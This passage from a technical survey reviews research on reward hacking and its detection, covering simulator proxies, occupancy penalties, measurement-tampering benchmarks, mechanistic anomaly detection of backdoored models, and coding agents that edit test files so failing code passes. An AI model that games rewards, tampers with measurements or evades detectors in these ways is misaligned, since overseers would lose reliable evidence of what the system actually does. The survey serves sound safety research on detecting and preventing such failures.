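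They also prove that tests on a fixed collection of answers can't detect this. A successful correction, a bias that has moved to another feature, and an overcorrection that makes answers worse can all produce identical results on these tests, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers the language model writes after training on the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

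Lamparth and colleagues measured these changes without setting up an alarm, but their results suggest which monitors would have worked. Monitoring answer length would have shown the drop the developer asked for, monitoring expressed confidence could have raised an alarm, and checking answers to factual questions would have revealed the harm. The team recommends optimising at least two different language models against a corrected reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery together with correctness. Answers to TriviaQA questions can be checked against a key, but someone still has to judge the quality of help with a difficult letter.

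## Traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators: measuring how far behaviour has moved

In a simulator, an experimenter can write two rewards, train an agent on one and score it with the other. This measures the gap between proxy and goal without anyone having to judge the results by eye. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine such pairs in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They call the scoring reward the "true" reward, although it is also written by a programmer and only stands in for the intended one.

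### Nine flawed rewards

The nine pairs come from four simulators. In the traffic simulator, a trained policy drives a few cars and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The policy receives the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, then sets its own cars' acceleration. The true reward is higher when commutes are short and acceleration is gentle.

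The pandemic simulator models a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the actual number of infections, and can tighten, relax or keep the restrictions. The true reward balances health, the economy and political cost. In the glucose simulator, the policy sets insulin doses for a patient with Type 1 diabetes. The last simulator is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river.

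Pan and colleagues sort the flaws in their proxies into three types:

| Type of error | What is wrong with the proxy | Example from traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | It includes the right concerns but balances them badly | Acceleration counts for too little |
| Wrong concept | It uses a different quantity to capture the same idea | Average speed replaces commute time |
| Wrong scope | It measures only part of the area or period | Only speeds near the merge count |

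They then trained policies with networks of different sizes. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks eventually earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. When the reward used average speed instead of commute time, small networks let their cars merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The much more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose while the people on the ramp stayed stuck.

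In the pandemic simulator, one proxy left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions before an outbreak was visible, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues point out that strict rules without clear signs of infection could cause unrest. Some flawed proxies did no harm. In Riverraid, a proxy for staying alive while shooting as little as possible produced agents that flew better and scored more points, although a few exploited a bug that froze the plane in a safe place.

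The networks were small and trained from scratch, so the results don't indicate how often current systems fail this way. The work's lasting value is its paired rewards, which later researchers used to test remedies.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues also asked whether a detector could find the bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy (a small or medium network with acceptable true reward) and other policies to classify as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers had labelled the other policies based on their true reward and dropped the ambiguous ones.

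The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measures the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the situation the unknown policy has reached. It scores the run by the average of these distances or by the difference between the largest and smallest. The table gives the AUROC for one measure of distance, the Hellinger distance.

| Task | Average distance | Range of distances |
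|---|---|---|
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Traffic merge, wrong weights | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Traffic merge, wrong scope | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Traffic merge, wrong concept | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Pandemic, wrong concept | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Neither score works in every case. When distance was measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, the average had an AUROC of only 0.452 on the pandemic task, which is worse than guessing. The samples were also small. The pandemic task had 13 policies, 6 of them problematic, so each AUROC on that task is based on only 42 comparisons.

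These detectors measure disagreement about what to do in a situation, not how unusual the situation is. Monitoring the situations themselves might have worked better, though Pan and colleagues did not try it. A monitor of average speed, which is what the proxy measures, would have shown apparent success. A monitor of each car's position and speed could have flagged a car standing on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. In the pandemic simulator, intensive-care use and restrictions might each have looked normal, so a monitor would have needed to check them together to detect strict rules when there were few patients.

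### A proxy that works for familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in terms of the situations a policy reaches. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for some behaviour they have in mind. A "base policy" represents that behaviour. For traffic, it imitates the model of human driving; for glucose, a conventional insulin controller; and for the pandemic, a mixture that includes strategies governments used.

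The definition of reward hacking uses a policy's occupancy measure, μ(s, a), which is the share of its time the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. A proxy is "r-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount on states and actions the base policy never visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

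The correlation therefore depends on the policy as well as the two rewards. In the merging task, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the speed proxy and the true reward when they ran their own trained policies, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one under human-like driving. Although the first group compared whole runs and the second compared individual moments, the contrast fits the definition, because high average speed is a good sign only while nobody is blocking the ramp.

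### A lower bound on the true reward

If the proxy is reliable where the base policy goes, a new policy should be safer the less it departs from those places. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of this (Theorem 5.1). Let G be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and let T be its gain in true reward. Each is a difference in average reward per step, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

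T ≥ (1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where r is the correlation and χ² (chi-squared) is the divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ (μ_new(s, a) − μ_base(s, a))² / μ_base(s, a)

The sum runs over all states and actions. Dividing by μ_base heavily penalizes time spent where the base policy rarely goes. Suppose a car is stopped on the ramp 1% of the time under the base policy and 50% under the new one. Counting only "stopped" and "moving", χ² is about 24. If the car is stopped only 0.01% of the time under the base policy, χ² is about 2,500. Between the same two cases, the KL divergence, which developers of language models commonly use, rises only from 1.6 to 3.9.

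In the proof, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. Changing how often a policy visits each state can move this part's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Suppose the new policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward, so G = 1. The table gives the smallest T that the bound allows.

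| Correlation | χ² = 1.44 | χ² = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (r = 0.9) | 0.53 | −0.34 |
| Weak (r = 0.3) | −0.48 | −6.2 |

A negative entry means that the bound can't rule out a fall in true reward, not that the reward does fall. A policy needs a χ² of at least 1 to gain one standard deviation of proxy reward. With the strong correlation, the bound guarantees an improvement until χ² reaches about 5.3. With the weak correlation, it does so only until about 1.1, barely above the minimum needed for that gain.

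### Penalising visits or actions

Based on this bound, Laidlaw and colleagues train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², a method they call occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). Realistic simulators have too many states to list, so they train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the base policy's state-action pairs from the new policy's. Its output estimates how much more often the new policy visits each pair.

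Developers of language models more often penalise changes in action probabilities. In the glucose simulator, this penalty can miss a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions stay close to those of the base policy, but the small reductions add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement (Theorem A.5). In their construction, the proxy reverses the values of a good state and a bad state. The two rewards agree in other states, which keeps the overall correlation positive. Suppose the base policy moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 1% per step and never returns, while a new policy does so with probability 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the time spent in these two states falls from about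 half to about a third. For any penalty strength, the probabilities can be small enough that the gain in proxy reward outweighs the penalty.

The next table gives the median true reward from five training runs, where higher is better. Both penalties use χ², at whichever strength worked best. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the glucose rewards of Pan and colleagues, so the proxy is the cost of insulin and the true reward is the patient's health. In the tomato gridworld, a robot is meant to water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered.

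| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The results from Laidlaw and colleagues are direct evidence that it matters where one measures shift. In glucose, they tried 21 versions of the action penalty, and none had a median above the base policy's. The occupancy penalty recovered about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In traffic, the two penalties gave similar results. What the occupancy measure includes also matters. Leaving out actions and comparing only states gave a worse result in traffic (−2.18) and a better one in the pandemic (−10.68).

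Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a language model that answers single questions. In this setting the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the model's answer doesn't affect which question comes next. The choice between χ² and KL still mattered a little. The median win rate against the original model's answers was 52.8% with χ² and 51.5% with KL, but one of the five KL runs had a win rate of only 11.9%. The researchers expect the two kinds of penalty to differ when training covers conversations or tool use.

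Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best strength for each penalty, which a real developer can't do. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. A poor choice can make the policy much worse. At the highest strength tested in glucose, the occupancy penalty scored −113.3, well below the base policy. The experiments also used the discriminator to shape training rather than to raise alarms. An operator could set an alarm on the same estimates, but these results don't show how often it would be false.

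### The price of measuring everything

With an occupancy measure over the whole state, the designer doesn't have to decide which variables matter. During training, an irrelevant variable such as a kitchen's wallpaper cancels out of the comparison if it varies in the same way whatever the robot does, because it affects both policies' occupancy equally. But if someone moves the robot to a kitchen with wallpaper that the base policy never encountered, μ_base is zero for every state there. The divergence is then infinite and the bound no longer applies, even if the robot still washes dishes well.

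The penalty also discourages useful new behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can't support a better policy that has to visit states the base policy never visits. They also construct cases where the bound never rises above zero even though a better policy uses only familiar states and actions (Lemma A.3). In the pandemic simulator, the occupancy penalty in the table achieved only about 11% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Some of that shortfall may be due to the proxy, which omits political cost.

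A shorter list of variables would reduce this drawback. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound holds for states alone if neither reward depends on the action. The same proof should work for any set of variables that determines both rewards, and merging states that differ only in other variables can never increase χ². The list could then omit the wallpaper. However, it has to include everything the true reward depends on, not just the inputs to the proxy. In traffic, a list limited to speeds would leave out how long people have been waiting on the ramp. Writing the shorter list therefore requires knowing a good deal about the goal, and designers who don't know that much can measure the whole state instead.

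### Preparing for every reward that fits

ORPO trains on one proxy and limits how far the policy moves. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these, much as the Lavaland robot planned for the worst candidate reward. With the same symbols as before, they prove that

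T ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

This is a more accurate estimate of the worst case. The lowest possible value rises from −6.2 to −2.4 for the weak correlation with χ² = 9, and from 0.53 to 0.61 for the strong correlation with χ² = 1.44. The new bound changes how training ranks the policies, but it doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policy, because both bounds cross zero at the same point, where χ² = G² / (1 − r²).

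The guarantee assumes that the true reward has the chosen correlation r with the proxy and that the new policy visits only states that the base policy visited. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Unlike the selection for ORPO, this method doesn't use the true reward.

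The new policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is partly expected, because the new method trains for that measure and ORPO doesn't. Liu and colleagues also left out runs that visited states or actions the base policy never visited, and reported the time spent there separately.

A broad set of possible rewards can make a policy too cautious. In a second version, Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. An engineer can then use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy is most vulnerable to. This version performed best when the feature list was right. When they scored it with features that were missing during training, its performance fell, while that of the general version hardly changed.

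Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's policies still visited states the base policy rarely or never reached, because the discriminator received too few updates to recognise them. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits and improved worst-case returns. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminators detected no states that the base policy hadn't visited. Liu and colleagues caution that the network may have failed to detect rare events, so an operator who used it as an alarm couldn't treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing had changed.

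### When the agent is very capable

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens without any such limit. It assumes an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed proxy, which scores outcomes but not the actions that led to them. A policy chosen with no information about the environment or the goal is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to the goal may rearrange the world to suit that reward. The paper defines a catastrophe as a result below a threshold set somewhere between the results of these two cases.

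To stay above the threshold, the proxy has to contain a minimum amount of information about the goal (Theorem 1):

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the best average chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome it aims for. D is how far the safety threshold lies above the results of maximising an unrelated reward. The formula divides by p because the proxy has to identify many good outcomes if most of them turn out to be unattainable.

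Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The requirement depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.5, a comparison value of 0.01 and p at one in a million, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

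The theorem also assumes that the goal's scores for different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good does not help predict whether similar ones are. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a score, but the groups are still independent. Human preferences are more regular than that, and it is unclear how much of the requirement would hold under a more realistic assumption.

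Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can do better than an uninformed policy, even if the proxy contains very little information about the goal. For any amount of information, there is some proxy and some limit on optimisation for which this holds (Theorem 3). They name closeness to a base policy as one practical limit, which is another reason to measure how far behaviour has moved. But the theorem doesn't show which proxy or limit to use, and they warn that any limit also reduces the value the system can produce. They suggest studying agents that continue to learn people's preferences during use, so that the proxy isn't fixed.

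## Diamond in a vault: detecting measurements that no longer track the goal

In the traffic simulator, average speed was a good sign of short commutes until the trained policy blocked the ramp. The speed readings stayed accurate, but the relation between speed and commute time had changed. An operator can monitor this relation, the measurement link, alongside the reward's inputs, the policy's features and the designer's goal. The monitor has to detect when a measurement's relation to the goal has changed since somebody last checked it, which doesn't require judging whether the policy's behaviour is good.

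### A faulty thermometer and a cold boiler

Suhr and colleagues, whose test separates a broken pressure gauge from a real change in pressure, call a false reading a measurement anomaly and a real change in the process behind the reading a mechanism anomaly. With X* for a variable's true value and X for its recorded value:

X* = f(parents of X*, noise), unless a mechanism anomaly replaces it

X = X*, unless a measurement anomaly replaces it

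They illustrate the difference on a graph of four variables, W ← X → Y → Z. As an invented example, let X be how far a boiler's gas valve is open, W the amount of gas the boiler burns, Y the temperature of its water, and Z the temperature of a radiator the water heats.

| What has happened | Valve (X) | Gas (W) | Water (Y) | Radiator (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Half open | 5 m³ | 70° | 60° |
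| The water thermometer is faulty | Half open | 5 m³ | 40° | 60° |
| The boiler no longer heats properly | Half open | 5 m³ | 40° | 30° |
| The radiator thermometer is faulty | Half open | 5 m³ | 70° | 30° |
| The radiator is blocked | Half open | 5 m³ | 70° | 30° |

A water reading of 40° is too low for a half-open valve, and the radiator's temperature indicates why. If the radiator is hot, the water reading conflicts with both the valve and the radiator, so the thermometer is probably faulty. If the radiator is at 30°, as expected from water at 40°, only the relation between valve and water has changed. The gas reading confirms that the valve is half open. The last two rows are identical because nothing in the graph depends on the radiator. An engineer would need another variable, such as the temperature of the room, to tell them apart.

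A hot radiator could also mean the water really is cold and something else is heating the radiator. Suhr and colleagues prefer explanations with fewer faults. If faults are independent and each has a 1% probability, a single fault is about 100 times as likely as a particular pair. The method can still misclassify a rare but normal value as a fault.

They tested the method on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record listed a distance of 9.4 miles for a ride of 0.2 minutes, which would require more than three times the speed of sound. The fare and the coordinates both fitted a very short trip, so the distance was almost certainly wrong. Another record listed a $52 fare for 1.8 miles. This was a mechanism anomaly, since the fare was real but came from the flat rate for JFK airport instead of the meter. On a benchmark recorded from physical test equipment, the method found 90% of the variables at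 fault when the faults were medium-sized and it had the correct causal graph. On a different dataset with weaker faults, it and all its competitors did poorly.

The method assumes that a recorded value has no effects of its own and that faults occur independently. Both assumptions are doubtful for a reinforcement-learning agent. An agent chooses its next action from what it observes, so a false reading changes what happens next, much as a faulty thermostat can make a house cold. And if a reward depends on several measurements, training favours any behaviour that makes them all look good at once, so their faults can occur together.

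### Three measurements of one fact

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a benchmark for measurement faults that occur together. It uses short Python programs in which a vault initially holds a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" each take several actions. The program then checks the vault's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed description. All three results are normally positive if the diamond is still there, but some sequences of actions remove the diamond and still leave all three positive. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives.

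The training data has two parts. The trusted set contains 5,000 programs built from simple actions, and the three measurements are correct in all of them. Half of these programs keep the diamond and half lose it. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs that can also include more complicated actions.

| Measurements in the untrusted set | Is the diamond there? | Share | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
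| All positive | Yes | 40% | 8,000 |
| All positive | No | 10% | 2,000 |
| All negative | Almost always no | 35% | 7,000 |
| Mixed | Almost always no | 15% | 3,000 |

If each measurement failed independently 1% of the time, all three would fail together about once in a million programs. In the untrusted set they fail together in 10% of programs, a proportion Roger and colleagues chose. A method looking for the explanation with the fewest faults would probably conclude the diamond was still there.

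Suppose a reward were computed from these three measurements. A monitor of the reward's inputs could flag the 3,000 mixed programs, as it could the disagreeing sensors in Lavaland. But it would miss all 2,000 fake positives, because three positive results were common in the trusted set. A monitor for unfamiliar program text would catch more of the fake positives, but it would also flag many of the 8,000 real positives, which can contain the same new kinds of action. The benchmark has no trained policy to monitor, because Roger and colleagues wrote the possible actions by hand.

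### Reading a network that predicts the measurements

Roger and colleagues look for the missing information inside a neural network. They train a small language model to predict the measurements from the program's text. On untrusted programs, it predicts whether all three will be positive with an AUROC of 0.93. To do this well, the network probably has to track whether the diamond is there. The researchers try to extract that information without being told, for any untrusted program, whether the diamond is really there.

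A classifier trained on the trusted set could learn either "the diamond is there" or "all three measurements are positive", because both are true of exactly the same programs in that set. CoinRun's training levels had the same weakness, because they didn't distinguish the coin from the wall.

Four other methods also use the untrusted set. Three of them train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity.

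| Method | What it does | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tampering | Trains a probe to separate untrusted programs with mixed measurements from trusted ones | Mixed measurements suggest that interference partly failed, and successful interference may look similar inside the network |
| Dirtiness | Trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives | Fake positives may differ more from trusted programs than real positives do |
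| Concept erasure | Removes the direction of internal activity that separates "all positive" from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted set | The probe can no longer simply repeat the measurements |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Retrains the network to predict "all positive" without the untrusted programs that had a negative measurement | The network has less reason to connect signs of interference with that prediction |

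Roger and colleagues score each method by its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. Their ceiling is the performance of classifiers trained on the true labels, which an operator wouldn't have. On the vault data, all four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper's results section says none of them came close to the ceiling, but its summary of the datasets says all four nearly matched it.

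The other three datasets were harder. In the first, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to make a profit, and an auditor checks the result in three ways. The tampering probe did best but was far from perfect. Some classifiers trained on the trusted stories had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank false successes above real ones. In the second, which is about edited text, the tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling. In the third, which pairs programs with test results, no method clearly beat the baselines.

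Failed attempts may explain part of the difference. An agent that tries to tamper with three measurements but succeeds with only two leaves an inconsistency that the tampering probe can learn from. The text and program datasets contain no strong evidence of this kind. Roger and colleagues couldn't determine whether the methods were at fault or the datasets were unrealistic. They also used fixed data, so the results don't show how a detector would perform against an agent rewarded in training for evading it.

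### The same answer from different processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, applies this idea to neural networks generally. It flags an output if the network's internal processing differed from the processing it used on trusted data, even if the output looks ordinary. In the vault example, a network may predict three positive results because the diamond is there or because of something else in the program.

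In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the approach on models they had trained to follow two rules. The models had to answer correctly when a question contained a name from one group, and use a faulty rule that was right only some of the time when the name came from another. The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, all with names from the first group. They then had to separate the two kinds of processing on the hardest quarter, with names they hadn't seen before.

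An earlier version of the data had only one name for each rule, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues created 16 names for each group to prevent this. Detection became harder on most tasks, which suggests some of the earlier success came from the names.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over all the detectors, for four tasks on which both models had learned the two rules.

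| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but on Llama's other two tasks they were about as accurate as guessing. The best detector trained only on trusted data averaged 0.852 across Mistral's tasks and 0.762 across Llama's. A detector that also used the unlabelled test questions averaged 0.936 and 0.791. This second detector would suit an operator who reviews past outputs more than one who has to stop the first failure.

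Running several similar detectors would add little protection. Across tasks and network layers, the AUROCs of two detectors that read the network's activity in different ways had a correlation of 0.97, so they tended to fail in the same places. Detectors that estimated how each part of the network affected the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. But simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve the results.

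### Changing the weights instead of reading the activity

An influence function estimates how strongly a network's behaviour on one input is connected to its behaviour on another. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use this idea to find outputs that trusted examples can't explain:

1. Make many small random changes to the network's weights, keeping them close to their trained values.
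2. After each change, calculate the loss for every trusted and test input. The loss rises as the network becomes less confident in the answer it originally gave.
3. Calculate the correlation between the test input's losses and those of each trusted input.
4. Average these correlations, and raise an alarm if the result is low.

Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings. A change that disrupts its processing of wings should raise the loss for every ordinary picture of an aeroplane. If the network labels another picture "aeroplane" because of a hidden trigger, the same change may have little effect on it. Invented losses after four changes show the calculation:

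| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | |
| Another ordinary aeroplane | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Picture with the trigger | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Most of the tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored defences on image models by how much they reduced successful attacks without reducing normal accuracy. A score of 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is perfect. Their method averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. Each detector used the alarm threshold that gave it the best score, which an operator couldn't identify without knowing which inputs were attacks. When only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger, the advantage shrank, with scores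 of 0.63 and 0.59.

The advantage was larger in language models. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four detectors that read internal activity reached 0.761. Another model had been trained to make its internal activity look normal when the trigger was present. The new method scored 1.000 and the best competitor 0.910, but that training targeted one of the competing detectors, and nobody trained a model to evade the new method.

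Lyons Keenan and colleagues also report a perfect AUROC on a quirky model whose faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. But the test used only the two original names, and its subject was arithmetic, the easiest for Johnston and colleagues' detectors. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the detector could analyse them all together. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would work on the tasks where the other detectors failed.

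The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a language model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read internal activity. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using the slower method to check the inputs it flags.

None of these experiments involved a failed measurement, and the theory behind the method may not apply to one. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would expose it, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues infer that the backdoor should depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect trusted answers. A network that predicts the vault's measurements is under no such constraint, so it could process real and fake positives in much the same way.

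### What the trusted data has to provide

All these detectors of unusual processing need trusted examples, which in practice come from a period when people knew the measurements were right. Roger and colleagues give the example of a system that first learns to imitate human demonstrations. At that stage, people understand its actions and can rule out interference with the measurements. Later, reinforcement learning may produce behaviour they can't interpret. In the gridworld, the trusted period would be the runs before the agent discovered the tile that adds fake diamonds.

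If the failure has already begun, a detector may learn to treat it as normal. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this by adding pictures with the trigger to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the basic method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares pictures class by class. Adding pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect. They point out that people must be able to trust the processing behind the examples in the trusted set as well as the outputs, and that the processing is harder to verify.

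Trusted examples can be correct and still be a poor guide to later cases. In Johnston and colleagues' science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. With Mistral, their detectors averaged an AUROC of only 0.524 on this task, but they did well on the population questions, which had a similar reversal.

Setting the alarm threshold raises the same problem. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, accepting a fixed rate of false alarms on trusted data, such as 5%. The rate could be higher in use if normal cases have also become less like the trusted data. Even at 5%, most alarms would be false when failures are rare. If 1 in 1,000 positive results is fake and the detector catches 90% of the fakes, it would raise about 55 false alarms for every fake it catches.

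The network must also represent the difference that the detector is looking for. A probe can't recover the diamond's location if the network predicts the measurements without representing that location. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's features may have lacked information about the coin because the agent could earn its reward without it. In the vault, researchers can use the true labels to check that the network has the information. Roger and colleagues say that no simple test can confirm whether a network works out the underlying fact before it predicts the measurements.

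Finally, unusual processing may do no harm. The JFK fare was an anomaly, but the passenger paid the correct price. Johnston and colleagues found the same difficulty in a language model. On Mistral, one standard detector separated the two rules with an AUROC of 0.790 when the rules gave different answers and 0.828 when they gave the same answer. It detected which rule the model had used, whether or not that rule led to a mistake.

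Similarly, in some programs in the vault data, the diamond is still there, but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. An operator who only wants to know whether the diamond is there should ignore such a program, but one who wants to discourage interference might want an alarm, because the same actions could hide a theft next time. Roger and colleagues left these programs out of their final test, so their scores don't favour either policy.

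### Computing the reward from beliefs

A designer could also stop rewarding the measurements directly. Everitt and colleagues analyse a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2012, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. The agent has a predictive model, and its belief state B is a summary of past observations and actions that the model uses to predict future observations. The gridworld's reward R(O; Θ^R) then becomes

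R = R(B; Θ^R)

Observations still matter because they inform the agent's beliefs. But taping a picture of a diamond to the lens would no longer earn a reward if the agent believed that the diamond in view was only a picture.

The agent's view in the gridworld is clear at first, and the agent can clear it again by trying to add a fifth fake diamond. To predict what it would then see, its model needs to represent the real diamonds separately from the fake ones. If the pictures covered the whole view permanently, later observations would no longer depend on the real diamonds, and a model trained only to predict observations could stop representing their locations. More generally, Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises.

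The reward code must also interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose the code reads the belief state (0.9, 0.1) as 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area. After further training, the predictive model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The code would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the world had changed.

An agent that expects its later actions to follow an updated model may try to prevent the update, because its current reward depends on the current representation. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no incentive to preserve or change its model when it plans as though it will use its current model to choose all its future actions. The result assumes that the reward code is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

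Even then, the agent may find belief states that the code misinterprets, and training would reward it for reaching them. A monitor that reads the same internal information doesn't create this pressure, as long as nobody uses its alarms to train the agent.

The vault benchmark gives some idea of how hard such a reward would be to write. Its network predicts measurements much as Hibbard's agent would predict observations, and a belief-based reward would have to detect the diamond from that network's internal state. Classifiers trained on the true labels could do this for the vault. The other methods had no labels for the untrusted programs, just as a designer would have none once the agent's behaviour became too complicated for people to check.

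## Coding agents rewarded by tests: when passing and working come apart

Nobody could check the vault's more complicated programs, so its detectors had to rely on trusted examples. Ordinary software looks easier to check, because anyone can run it and see what it does. Developers therefore often use code to compute a coding agent's reward from test results. Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands. In a simple version, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

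The designer wants software that works, but the reward depends only on the test results. An agent trained on it may learn to do whatever makes the tests pass, whether or not the software works.

### Other ways to pass

The designer has this chain in mind:

working code → test results → reward

Arrows also lead into the test results from the test files and from everything else that affects how the tests run. A program can pass because it works, because the tests check too little, because the agent copied the expected answers, or because the agent changed the tests. A good program can fail if the tests require something that wasn't in the task description.

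Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways this can happen. In the causal form, acting to raise a metric breaks the relation between the metric and the goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades raises the grades without teaching anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length in reward models as another example.

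Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India. The authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect the reward. In general, the agent changes another cause of the metric, one that was constant or unobserved when the designer studied how the metric related to the goal. Test files are such a cause. A pass is evidence about the code as long as programmers leave the test files alone.

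Suppose half of an agent's programs work, and the tests pass 95% of the working programs and 10% of the broken ones. About 90% of the passing programs work. Now suppose the agent learns to alter the tests so that 80% of the broken programs that would have failed pass instead. The pass rate rises from 52.5% to 88.5%, although the agent writes no more working programs than before, and the share of passing programs that work falls to about 54%.

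The reward code stays the same throughout. Monitoring its inputs, the test results, would show more tests passing, but this also happens when training succeeds. Monitoring the test files could flag the first edit.

### Tests that were wrong from the start

Tests can be a poor guide to whether code works even when no agent tries to exploit them. The SWE-bench benchmark uses issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue description and the old code, then has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see, which came with the original human fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

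Many of these tests were still flawed, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The audit covered 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4%:

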